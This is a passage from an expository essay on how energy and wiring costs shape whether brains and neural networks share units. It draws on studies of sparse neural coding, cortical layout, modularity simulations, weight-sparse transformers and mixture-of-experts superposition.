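A single idealized neuron is enough to show the principle. In each short time window it is either silent, which costs 1 unit of energy, or active, which costs r units. The fixed cost is part of both figures, so if activity adds nine times the fixed cost, r is 10. The neuron is active with probability p and there is no noise. The information it carries per window, in bits, is

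H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

This is zero if the neuron is always silent or always active, because its state is then predictable, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The average energy per window is

E = (1 − p) + rp = 1 + (r − 1)p

Information per unit of energy, H/E, is greatest where its derivative with respect to p is zero. That happens when H′E = HE′, or

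log<sub>2</sub>((1 − p)/p) × [1 + (r − 1)p] = (r − 1)H

After substituting the formula for H, most of the terms cancel, leaving log<sub>2</sub> p = r log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p). In other words,

p = (1 − p)<sup>r</sup>

An event with probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so rare events carry more information than common ones. At the best value of p, being active uses r times as much energy as being silent and carries r times as many bits. Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, prove a general version for neurons with any number of states. Without noise, a state that uses energy E<sub>j</sub> should have probability e<sup>−βE<sub>j</sub></sup>, where β is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two states that use 1 and r units of energy, this gives the equation above.

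| Cost of the active state (r) | Best p | Bits per neuron | Neurons needed for 100 bits | Energy for 100 bits | Energy for 100 bits if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 155 | 385 | 550 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 473 | 2,040 | 5,050 |

When activity takes a lot of energy, the way to carry 100 bits that uses the least energy is therefore to spread them over many neurons that are rarely active. At r = 100, this takes almost five times as many neurons as the half-active arrangement but 40 per cent of the energy. When a neuron's fixed energy use is high compared with the extra energy it uses when active, r is close to 1, and it takes less energy to have few neurons that are often active.

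Laughlin and Sejnowski report that the most efficient share of active neurons is between 1 and 16 per cent, based on estimates of the energy a neuron uses to signal and the fixed amount it uses whether or not it signals. Lennie's figure for human cortex is about 3 per cent, because a strong signal uses more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for the same 200 milliseconds. His ratio leaves out the fixed energy used for housekeeping. Including it roughly halves the ratio and raises the optimum to just under 6 per cent.

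The calculation assumes that the brain maximizes the information it gets per unit of energy. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that this assumption fits an animal exploring at leisure better than a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah needs information quickly, and if it needs more per second than the most energy-efficient activity level provides, the same neurons have to be active more often. Noise also changes the optimum. According to Laughlin and Sejnowski, doubling a neuron's signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many ion channels and therefore four times as much energy. This is another reason to divide information among many unreliable neurons rather than a few precise ones.

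### From rare activity to shared neurons

The high energy use of neural activity favours neurons that are rarely active, but these can be either dedicated or shared. A brain with many rarely active neurons can give some of them a single function. A neuron that responds to 30 unrelated things, each present 0.1 per cent of the time, is also rarely active, at only about 3 per cent of the time.

Attwell and Laughlin compared dedicated and shared neurons using an example in which a brain has to represent 100 conditions, only one of which occurs at a time. It could use 100 neurons and activate a different one for each condition. If it instead activates two neurons at a time, 15 are enough, because they form 105 different pairs. Each neuron then helps represent about 13 conditions. With three active at a time, ten neurons are enough, and each helps represent about 30 conditions.

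If R is the energy a neuron uses at rest and A is the extra energy it uses when active, the dedicated arrangement uses 100R + A, pairs use 15R + 2A and triples use 10R + 3A. When A equals R, the totals are 101R, 17R and 13R, so the arrangement with the most sharing uses the least energy. At four spikes a second, A was 6.4R in the original budget, which gives totals of about 106R, 28R and 29R and makes pairs slightly better than triples. The dedicated arrangement uses the least energy only if active neurons fire more than about 60 times a second. A higher A therefore favours less sharing, but it has to be very high before it favours none, because 15 neurons use so much less energy at rest than 100.

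The example works only if the conditions never occur together. If one condition activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active when both conditions occur. The same four are active when the condition for neurons 1 and 3 occurs with the condition for neurons 2 and 4, so the two cases look the same. The French-and-dog unit fails in a similar way on a French text about a dog. Dedicated neurons avoid this ambiguity.

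Energy has a simpler effect when whole circuits are shared, as in neural reuse. Suppose two tasks never occur together and each needs a circuit of 1,000 neurons to perform the same operation. Two dedicated circuits require upkeep for 2,000 neurons, while one shared circuit requires upkeep for 1,000. The number of spikes is the same either way, so sharing saves the upkeep of 1,000 neurons however much energy a spike uses. If spikes use more energy, that saving is a smaller fraction of the total energy use.

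As a rough estimate, a cortex that halved its number of neurons by sharing, while firing the same number of spikes, would save up to 20 per cent of its energy on the rat budget and 43 per cent on the human one. This assumes that the energy used regardless of spiking falls in proportion to the number of neurons. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites evidence that energy use rises roughly in proportion to neuron number in both rodents and primates. But a shared neuron may need extra synapses and longer fibres to reach the neurons each task requires. The extra membrane would need more ion pumping even at rest, which would reduce the saving.

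The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory reviewed brain-imaging studies and found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Giving an existing region another task should therefore add little to the brain's energy use, while growing a new region for that task would add all the energy the region uses at rest. However, the 5 per cent is only part of the energy that neural activity uses, because neurons also fire in a resting brain.

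Saving energy is thus a reason for brains to share neurons, but the human cortex does not seem to share them very much. One strongly active neuron in 312 is about 0.3 per cent, a tenth or less of the most efficient level. Lennie reconciles the two figures by supposing that activity is concentrated: if 3 per cent of the neurons in a working region are strongly active, less than 10 per cent of the cortex can be working at any moment. The rest still uses energy for upkeep. If saving energy were all that mattered, evolution should have favoured fewer neurons with more uses each. This inference depends on Lennie's uncertain estimate of spiking, though other evidence also suggests that activity is concentrated. The neurons that researchers typically record in human patients fire tens to hundreds of times a second, according to Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant*, so the rest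 must be much quieter.

Brains also keep some arrangements that use more energy than the alternatives. Seoane (2020), in *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, examines when a second circuit for the same job is worth its energy, with navigation as one example. A place cell typically fires when an animal is in one particular spot, so representing N places this way takes about N cells. A grid cell fires at many regularly spaced spots, and combinations of grid cells can identify the same places with a number of cells that grows only as log N. Mice have both types. Seoane suggests that grid cells supply a general map while place cells mark goals and obstacles on it. If so, grid cells can't replace place cells, even though fewer of them are needed to represent the same places.

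Seoane's discussion of language includes a possible reason for losing duplicate circuits that has little to do with energy. Newborns appear to have similar language circuits in both hemispheres, but usually only one side develops fully. Language disorders are more common in adults whose circuits seem symmetric. Seoane raises the possibility that the two circuits interfere with each other, so a brain might do better with one even if the second took no energy to run.

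### Energy use in highly connected regions

If sharing saves energy, regions that serve many functions should do more per unit of energy. Most relevant studies have looked at hubs, which are regions whose activity is correlated with that of many other regions. Neuroscientists call this correlation functional connectivity. A region that serves many tasks probably has many of these connections, but their number is only an indirect measure of how many tasks it serves.

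Hubs tend to have higher blood flow and use more glucose than other regions. Tomasi and colleagues (2013), in *Energetic cost of brain functional connectivity*, tested whether hubs nevertheless use less energy per connection. In 54 healthy volunteers at rest, they measured glucose use with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive form of sugar, and connectivity with MRI. Regions with higher glucose use had proportionally larger MRI signals. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites the study as evidence that hubs may be more energy-efficient, even though connectivity as a whole uses a lot of energy.

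One would expect such efficiency if hubs spread their fixed energy use over more connections. But larger MRI signals stand out more clearly from the noise, which makes a region's correlations with other regions easier to detect. Part of the link between energy and connectivity could therefore come from the measurement. The volunteers were at rest, so the study could not compare the energy a region used across different tasks.

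Later work makes a general rule about hubs less likely. Shokri-Kojori, Tomasi and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost*, compared each network's glucose use with its activity. Energy use was highest relative to activity in the frontoparietal networks, parts of which respond to many kinds of difficult task. If versatility made tissue efficient, these networks should have shown the opposite. A defender of sharing could answer that a versatile region still needs energy for upkeep when it is not performing a task, and that a measurement at rest misses the energy saved by not having a separate region for each task.

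Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026), in *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, used three PET and MRI datasets covering rest, cognitive tasks and Alzheimer's disease to estimate how much glucose use changes when connectivity changes. The change in glucose use was largest in the default mode network, which is most active when people are not attending to an outside task. It was intermediate in networks for touch and movement, and smallest in fronto-temporal networks. A correlation across the whole brain therefore averages over networks in which a given change in connectivity goes with quite different changes in glucose use.

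*Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* reports that the cortex's pattern of functional connections accounts for a substantial share of the regional differences in glucose use, more than randomly rearranged patterns do. The paper interprets this as a sign that the brain's organization optimizes energy use. The result shows that the pattern predicts where energy is used, but showing that it saves energy would require comparing the brain's total use with that of a brain organized differently.

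A more direct test of sharing would combine three measurements for each brain region: the number of kinds of task it serves (as in Anderson's survey), its glucose use, and its neuron count. The test would still miss the largest predicted saving, the energy needed to maintain the extra neurons that the brain never had to grow.

### Food restriction in mice

Padamsey and colleagues' experiment on mice comes closer to showing what happens when energy becomes scarcer than comparisons between regions can, because it changed the energy supply itself. They limited the food of male mice for a few weeks, until the animals weighed about 15 per cent less, then compared recordings from single neurons in their visual cortex with recordings from well-fed mice.

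The restricted mice saved energy at their synapses because each incoming signal let in a smaller current. Smaller currents would normally make a neuron fire less, but these neurons continued to fire at about the normal rate because of two other changes. Their resting voltage moved closer to the level at which they fire, and their membranes leaked less, so a given current had a larger effect.

These changes made the neurons less precise. With smaller currents and a voltage nearer the threshold, random fluctuations had more influence on when a neuron fired, which broadened its tuning. The mice also became worse at telling apart lines at similar angles. Giving restricted mice leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, restored the neurons' precision.

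The 2024 follow-up found no significant change in energy use or tuning in female mice on restricted food. Their leptin levels did not fall significantly either, although the males' did. The cortex therefore seems to respond to a hormonal signal about the body's reserves, and eating less does not always make it less precise.

The male mice's neurons did not take on any new function. They became less selective, which could be mistaken for more sharing, but they were doing the same job less accurately. The cortex saved energy without reducing its spikes or its number of neurons. This is evidence against any simple rule that a brain short of energy will share neurons more. It is weaker evidence against the neural-mass argument, because a mouse can't rebuild its cortex with fewer neurons in a few weeks. Savings from having fewer neurons would have to come from evolution or from growth early in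 life.

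## Does the cost of wiring favour sharing?

A brain that uses one circuit for two tasks has fewer neurons to maintain, but it has to connect that circuit to everything else that either task needs, and long connections take up a lot of space and energy.

Suppose a new task needs an operation that an existing circuit already performs. The brain can run fibres of total length d millimetres to that circuit, using c units of resources per millimetre, or it can grow and maintain a second copy beside the task's other parts, using u units. Sharing takes fewer resources when cd < u. If a copy takes 30 units and wiring takes 1 unit per millimetre, sharing is worthwhile as long as it needs less than 30 millimetres of fibre. If wiring takes 2 units per millimetre, the limit falls to 15 millimetres. On this reckoning, the more resources wiring takes relative to a second copy, the weaker the case for sharing.

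### How well do brains save wire?

The wiring-economy hypothesis is that evolution has kept the total length of a nervous system's connections close to the minimum. Connections can be shortened by linking mostly neighbouring parts, or by keeping the same connections and moving heavily connected parts closer together. Engineers who lay out computer chips call the second problem component placement.

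*Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues, 2002) provides the best-known evidence that brains solve the placement problem well. Cherniak had already studied the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons and 11 clusters of neurons called ganglia. A computer can check all of the about 40 million ways to assign the ganglia to 11 positions, and the worm's actual layout needs the least wire.

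The cat's cortex is much harder to study because it has 57 areas, and nobody had measured the lengths of most connections between them. As a substitute for length, Cherniak and colleagues deducted points from a layout whenever two connected areas did not share a border. They had adequate data for 39 areas, which process vision, hearing and touch. They shuffled the positions of these areas at random, keeping the connections the same, and compared the results with the real cortex. In three samples of 100 billion layouts each, none scored better than the real one.

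So the cat's cortex has a far better layout than a typical random one, but not necessarily the best possible. Thirty-nine areas can be arranged in about 10<sup>46</sup> ways, so even if only one layout in 100 billion were better than the real one, there would be about 10<sup>35</sup> better layouts. Cherniak and colleagues quickly found some using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best layouts found so far and keeps the improvements.

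They reply that part of an optimal layout need not be optimal by itself, because the best arrangement of the whole may require a worse arrangement of some parts. They call this the Size Law and have some evidence for it. In the macaque visual cortex, sets of about four areas were arranged no better than a typical random layout, but fewer than one in a million random layouts were better than the real arrangement of 17 areas. This trend is suggestive, but the Size Law also makes their claim about the whole cortex hard to refute while the data cover only part of it.

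The scoring method is another weakness. Most connections in cat and macaque cortex run between areas that don't share a border, and the method scores a connection that skips one area the same as one that crosses the whole brain. Cherniak and colleagues compared the score with actual wire length in 100,000 random layouts of the worm's ganglia. The score accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in wire length, although the layouts with the very best scores did have very little wire.

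Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, used distances instead of borders. They took the three-dimensional positions of 95 macaque cortical areas and the 2,402 known connections between them, then had a computer search for placements that needed less wire. It found one that used 32 per cent less for the macaque cortex, and one that used 48 per cent less for 277 individual neurons of *C. elegans*. Cortical areas differ greatly in size, so some of the swaps in the macaque cortex would be physically awkward. But when they allowed only swaps between areas whose sizes differed by no more than 5 per cent, the wiring could still be shortened by 12.5 per cent.

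They also tried swapping every possible pair of macaque areas, and 29 per cent of the swaps shortened the total wiring. If the layout of the cortex had evolved mainly to save wire, so many swaps should not shorten it. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* similarly reports that, in all 280 young adults in its sample, a different placement of brain regions would have needed less wire.

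The extra length comes from long connections. More than a tenth of the macaque connections join areas over 40 millimetres apart, in a cortex where the greatest possible separation is 69 millimetres. Kaiser and Hilgetag built comparison networks with the same areas and the same number of connections, but connected neighbouring areas wherever possible. The comparison networks used up to 90 per cent less wire, but a signal from the back of the brain to the front had to pass through a series of intermediate areas. The macaque cortex has some direct connections between back and front.

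Kaiser and Hilgetag conclude that brains have long connections, despite the extra wiring, partly because they reduce the number of processing steps. The real networks come close to the smallest possible average number of steps, but randomly connected networks come very close too, so almost any network with many long connections would probably do the same. The comparison shows that long connections can reduce processing steps, but it is weaker evidence that evolution kept them for that reason.

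The two research groups disagree less than they seem to. Most random layouts use so much wire that a brain's layout can use less than billions of them do and still use far more than the minimum. Both sets of results fit a brain that saves wire but makes long connections when they are useful enough. Sharing between distant regions therefore takes more wire, but distance doesn't rule it out.

### Anderson's argument from scattered functions

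Anderson uses the cost of wiring to argue that local circuits have fixed workings. The parts of recently evolved functions, such as language, are widely scattered, even though long connections use more resources than short ones. If any local circuit could easily learn any job, a new function could recruit nearby tissue, and its parts would stay close together. They would also stay close together if evolution grew a new, dedicated set of circuits for each function. Anderson infers that the distant circuits must perform operations that nearby tissue can't easily take over.

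In the inequality cd < u, adaptable tissue would make u small, because nearby tissue could be trained into a second copy of a distant circuit. If a function uses long connections anyway, u must be large. On this reasoning, wiring is an obstacle to reuse, and the brain reuses distant circuits despite the wiring required because the alternatives would be worse.

The data on scatter first appeared in Anderson, *Evolution of cognitive function via redeployment of brain areas*, which analyzes 135 brain-imaging experiments. Anderson measured scatter using Brodmann areas, the numbered areas of a standard map of the cortex. Areas that share a border are one step apart, areas with one other area between them are two steps apart, and so on. The scatter of a task is the average number of steps between every pair of areas it activates.

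| Type of task | Experiments | Regions activated per task | Average steps between areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39 | 5.26 | 3.13 |
| Perception | 42 | 4.88 | 3.71 |
| Imagery | 18 | 6.39 | 3.97 |
| Language | 36 | 7.81 | 4.82 |

Language tasks were significantly more scattered than attention tasks (p = 0.0003) and perception tasks (p = 0.012). The other four differences were not significant. A common correction for multiple testing lowers the threshold for six comparisons from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the difference between language and attention meets it. A larger 2008 study by Anderson again found language the most scattered, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, imagery, visual perception, action and attention.

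Part of the difference may arise because language tasks activated more regions than the others. Eight areas in one unbroken patch are farther apart on average than five areas in such a patch. This can't be the whole explanation, since perception tasks activated slightly fewer regions than attention tasks, but those regions were somewhat more scattered.

The argument also depends on knowing which functions evolved recently. Language clearly did, but the rest of the ranking is harder to match with evolutionary age. In the larger study, emotion was significantly more scattered than attention, though there is no obvious reason to think that emotion evolved later.

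Even for language, scatter alone doesn't show reuse, because it could have another cause. Speech requires hearing and control of the mouth, and the cortical areas for these are in different lobes. A language system built entirely from new circuits might still spread out to be near both. The language areas that Fedorenko and colleagues and Wolna and colleagues mapped lie in both the frontal and temporal lobes but respond to little besides language, so a function can evidently be scattered without sharing all of its parts.

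A separate problem with Anderson's prediction about older brain regions is that it assumes the back of the cortex is older than the front. Most mammals have a motor cortex, which suggests that it is old, but it is in the front half, so position is a poor guide to age in at least some cases. The visual areas are at the back, and they may be active in many imaging tasks because those tasks involve looking at something. Experimenters subtract the activity of a control task to remove such effects, but this may not remove them completely. In the 135 experiments, position accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in how many tasks activated an area, which would be weak evidence about age even if position were a good guide to it.

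Anderson also has to explain how functions can be scattered across a brain whose layout Cherniak and colleagues describe as nearly optimal. (He says their cat study covered all 57 areas, but it covered 39.) He gives four reasons. The first is that saving neural mass matters as well as saving wire. The second comes from Cherniak's own theory, which predicts that parts of an optimal layout will be less optimal than the whole. The third is that some parts can be further from optimal than others. Fourth, he predicts that the areas behind a recent function should have a worse layout than those behind an old one, because evolution has had less time to move them closer together.

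The first three reasons show that the two theories can both be true, but they would fit almost any pattern of scatter. The fourth could be wrong, and measuring the connections between the areas that each function uses would test it. Anderson suggested combining maps of the brain's wiring with databases of imaging experiments. His measure of scatter can't test the fourth reason, because it counts borders between active areas whether or not those areas are connected.

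Another of his findings suggests that reuse needs a lot of wiring. Tasks from different domains activated many of the same regions, but each domain had its own pattern of regions that were active together. If circuits do the same work in every task, the differences between tasks must come from how the brain combines them. Sharing could then reduce the number of circuits a brain needs, with some of the resources saved going to the connections that different combinations require.

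### Simulations that charge for connections

Simulations can vary the cost of wiring while everything else stays the same. Several use the what-where task, in which a network's input is one of nine small patterns in one of nine positions on a grid. One set of outputs has to identify the pattern, and another its position.

Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, gave each unit a position in space and penalized strong connections more heavily the longer they were. When the "what" outputs and the "where" outputs were in different places, the network also learned to handle the two kinds of information in different places.

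In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria measured sharing more directly. The networks had a layer of hidden units between the inputs and the outputs, and each unit could connect to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. Simulated evolution set the number of each type by replacing the slowest learners in each generation of 100 networks with altered copies of the fastest.

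When the networks could have every possible connection, all the hidden units ended up serving both tasks. This happened with nine hidden units, the fewest that worked, and also with 1,000, when units were not scarce. Bullinaria's explanation is that full connectivity adds computing power, and that this outweighed the interference between the tasks.

Bullinaria then limited the networks to a fraction of the possible connections, regardless of length. In networks with 72 hidden units, the number of shared units fell almost linearly as connections became scarcer. It reached about zero when half of the connections were available and stayed there with fewer. A natural explanation is that a network uses exactly half of the possible connections between hidden units and outputs if every hidden unit connects to all the outputs of one task and none of the other's.

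Separation also had causes other than scarce connections. Bullinaria tried two other pairs of tasks, in which networks classified a stream of new examples in two different ways. For one pair, sharing again gave way to separate units as connections became scarcer. For the other, separate units evolved even with full connectivity, because the harm from interference outweighed the benefit of the extra connections. Earlier what-where simulations had favoured separate units when they used a learning rule that recovers poorly from interference, but separate units lost their advantage under a better rule.

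Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks with and without a penalty on connections and measured their modularity, the degree to which a network consists of densely connected groups with few connections between them. Each network took an eight-pixel image as input, four pixels on the left and four on the right, and its task was to detect whether both halves contained one of a set of target patterns. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. In the other, it also favoured a lower sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

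The results after 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition, were quite different:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Q compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. A simpler penalty on the number of connections, regardless of length, had much the same effect. The effect was also much the same when the input positions were shuffled, so the separation didn't depend on the left and right inputs being in different places.

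Surprisingly, networks do better when they also have to save wire. Clune and colleagues found that perfect networks exist at many levels of modularity, including low ones, so modules weren't necessary for a perfect score. They suggest that the wiring penalty made good solutions easier to find. The penalised networks had fewer units and connections to adjust, and a mutation in a modular network is less likely to disrupt both halves of the problem. This advantage probably depends on the task, which divides into left and right. When they used a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, the penalty still increased modularity, but to a lower level.

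An earlier simulation had also produced modularity by penalizing the length of connections during learning, but Clune and colleagues note that other learning algorithms did not reproduce it. They reproduced their own result with logic problems, and another group did so when designing computer chips. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a penalty for connections also causes modules to form a hierarchy. Networks without the penalty did not develop one, even when the task itself was hierarchical.

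Modular networks can still involve sharing, though, because the units within a module might each serve several functions. More recent simulations of this kind use recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them from one moment to the next, with units at fixed positions in space. When these networks learn to solve inference problems under spatial constraints, they become modular, with functionally similar units near one another, but individual units have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of task variables. The cost of wiring seems to discourage sharing between distant groups much more than among neighbours.

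Learning can also make some connections worth the extra wire. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* trained recurrent networks with the spatial arrangement of real brain regions. Their connections first came to match this arrangement, then matched it less closely as the networks learned the task. This resembles Kaiser and Hilgetag's view that the brain limits its wiring except where a connection is useful enough.

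### Language models with few connections

A language model's connections have no length, but engineers can limit their number. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They hoped it would reduce superposition, because a unit with few connections can't easily take part in many different computations, and spreading one concept over many units uses up connections.

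After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity.

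These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The complete circuit for closing quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has begun, another registers which kind of mark began it, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the closing mark belongs. Removing the circuits badly damaged the model's performance on the tasks, so the model was using them.

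A small circuit can still share its parts with others. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses only nine. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six components have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also report that some units remain polysemantic, especially in the circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition might be useful to a model even when connections are scarce, or that their models were still too narrow to avoid it.

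*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper tests whether a weight's role can be explained on its own. It uses Gao and colleagues' coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and another dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed this test, far more than in the dense ones. Limiting the number of connections therefore seems to make the connections more specialized, as well as the units they join.

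This separation makes models less efficient. When Gao and colleagues removed more weights from a model of a given size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this difference is due to inefficient methods that leave many units unused, so a model gains less from sharing than the full difference. Still, Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

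Adding units made up for some of the loss. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and improved its predictions. The wider model had more units to spread those connections across, and more possible places to put them. Scarce connections and plentiful units thus both led to less sharing. This fits the toy models of superposition, in which networks share dimensions because they have too few.

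### When the parts already exist

In Bullinaria's, Clune's and Gao's experiments, penalising or limiting connections led to more dedicated parts. But dedicated parts were easy to form in these experiments, because units carried little or no penalty (u was close to zero) and could be shaped for either task from the start.

A brain that is evolving a new function, by contrast, already has circuits that work. Producing a second copy of one would require mutations, and the copy would need upkeep. If u is large enough, connecting to the old circuit is worthwhile even over a long distance. Anderson's scattered functions may be examples of this.

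In one experiment, Clune and colleagues took networks that could perfectly detect whether both halves of the image contained a target, and changed the task to detecting whether either half did. The networks could keep their detectors for the two halves and change only the step that combined them. Those that had evolved with a penalty on connections adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. With the tasks in the opposite order, they took 12 generations, compared with 222.5.

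A penalty on wiring can produce dedicated parts that are easier to reuse later. Unlike in neural reuse, however, the networks no longer had to do the old task. If they had needed to do both tasks, changing a detector to help one could have harmed the other.

The inequality cd < u also leaves something out, which is that a second copy of a circuit contains wiring of its own. If w is the total length of the fibres inside the copy and u<sub>0</sub> is the cost of everything else in it, then u = u<sub>0</sub> + cw, and sharing costs less when

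c(d − w) < u<sub>0</sub>

If reaching the existing circuit takes less fibre than wiring a new one (d < w), sharing costs less, whatever the cost of fibre per millimetre. If it takes more, a second copy costs less once fibre is costly enough. Suppose that a copy contains 20 millimetres of fibre and that u<sub>0</sub>, the rest of its cost, is 30. If reaching the existing circuit takes 40 millimetres, then at 1 unit per millimetre sharing costs 40 and a copy costs 50, but at 2 units per millimetre sharing costs 80 and a copy costs 70. If reaching the existing circuit takes 10 millimetres, sharing costs less in both cases.

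When wiring takes more resources, distant functions are therefore more likely to use separate circuits, while functions that are close together, or that need a large and densely wired circuit, can still share one. This would explain the recurrent networks that had separate modules but mixed selectivity within them. It also implies that when a brain shares a distant circuit, it does so because another would be hard to make, despite the resources the wiring takes.

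A simulation could test this by training a network on one task, then adding a second task that needs one of the same operations while requiring the network to keep its first ability. The experimenters would separately vary the penalty for connections, the penalty for new units and the distance to the existing circuit. If increasing the penalty for connections, but not for units, made long-distance sharing more common, the account given here would be wrong.

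## What if only active units cost anything?

Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition helps largely because an ordinary network has to evaluate even its idle units. They expect that if a network evaluated only its active units, giving each feature its own unit would usually work at least as well as superposition.

### The idle-unit argument

Suppose that ten unrelated features each occur on one input in 1,000. If each has its own unit, the network evaluates ten units on every input, although all ten are idle about 99 per cent of the time. If the features share one unit, the network does a tenth of the arithmetic. Superposition makes use of the time when the network would otherwise be evaluating idle units, and rare features leave a lot of it. A language model contains information about people with only a modest public presence, for example, who presumably come up in far fewer than one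 in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

If only active units use resources, sharing a unit saves almost nothing. Ten dedicated units produce an average of 0.01 activations per input, and one shared unit produces 0.00996. The small difference comes from inputs on which two of the features occur together, and sharing causes cross-talk on those same inputs. A network could therefore split the shared unit into ten dedicated ones and become more accurate with almost no increase in activations. In preliminary comparisons of loss reduction per activation, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition was not the best choice, although it became as good as dedicated units in the limit.

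Penalizing activity differs from letting a network add idle units without penalty. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models with an L1 penalty, which adds the total activity of the hidden layer to the loss (though in other networks such penalties can create polysemantic units). In effect, the penalty removes features below some level of importance, especially those that don't line up with a single unit. A feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the total activity if it lies along one unit's axis, but about 1.41 if it lies halfway between two, because it then activates each by about 0.71. The layer was no wider than before, so there were no spare units to represent the removed features, and the error rose.

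Mixture-of-experts networks come closer to using resources only for active units, because a small router chooses which blocks of units, or experts, run on each input. Units that are useful only for German text, for instance, don't need to run on French text. A layer with eight times as many units as an ordinary layer needs about the same amount of arithmetic if only one eighth of them run at a time. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted less superposition in these networks. Unneeded units still use some resources, because a whole expert runs even if the input needs only one of its units, and idle experts take up memory.

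### Experts in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction by adding a router to the toy model. Their networks had to compress and rebuild 100 equally important features. All four had 20 hidden units and about the same number of parameters, but they differed in how many units ran at once. (A dense network is an ordinary one, without experts.)

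| Network | Units per expert | Experts run per input | Units run per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The measure of superposition was the estimated number of features per dimension in each expert, averaged over experts and weighted by how often each one ran. The dense network had the most features per dimension. This figure fell towards one, where features no longer need to share dimensions, as the number of experts increased. But the dense network had the lowest reconstruction loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, however rare the features were. The gap narrowed with more experts.

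The dense network's advantage is unsurprising because this comparison differs from the one in the idle-unit argument. Elhage and colleagues imagined adding units while keeping the amount of arithmetic constant, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues kept the number of units constant and ran fewer of them. Their experts therefore had no extra units to spread features across. In a smaller example with 20 features and six units, the dense network represented ten features, while three experts with two units each represented eight. Routing reduced superposition partly by placing features in different experts, where they can't interfere with each other, but the networks also lost some of the capacity that superposition provides.

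In another set of experiments, closer to the original argument, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the number of active units constant and added experts, using two or three features. The average loss fell, and some experts had much less superposition than the dense network. With three features and two active units, the dense network dropped the third feature when it was common and relatively unimportant, but networks with more experts represented it more strongly. The sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, representing it in shared units and giving it its own unit mostly became gradual.

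Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network that would not need superposition because it has a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together, each with enough units for its combination. With 100 features, five of them active at a time, that takes about 75 million experts. Almost all of them would be idle on any input, so the scheme is attractive only if idle units use no resources.

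These are still toy networks. Their features are artificial and independent, their only task is to reproduce the input, and their routers are simpler than those in language models. Their loss also doesn't penalize activity, so the experiments test how routing affects superposition but not how a network responds to such a penalty.

### Experts in language models

Nobody has a list of all the features in a full-size model, so Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. They tested how well a few units could identify each concept in 12 language models, some dense and some with experts.

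For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the units whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, then trained a simple classifier on those units alone. They varied the number of units from 1 to 64, tried every layer (and every expert, in models that had them), and kept the best result.

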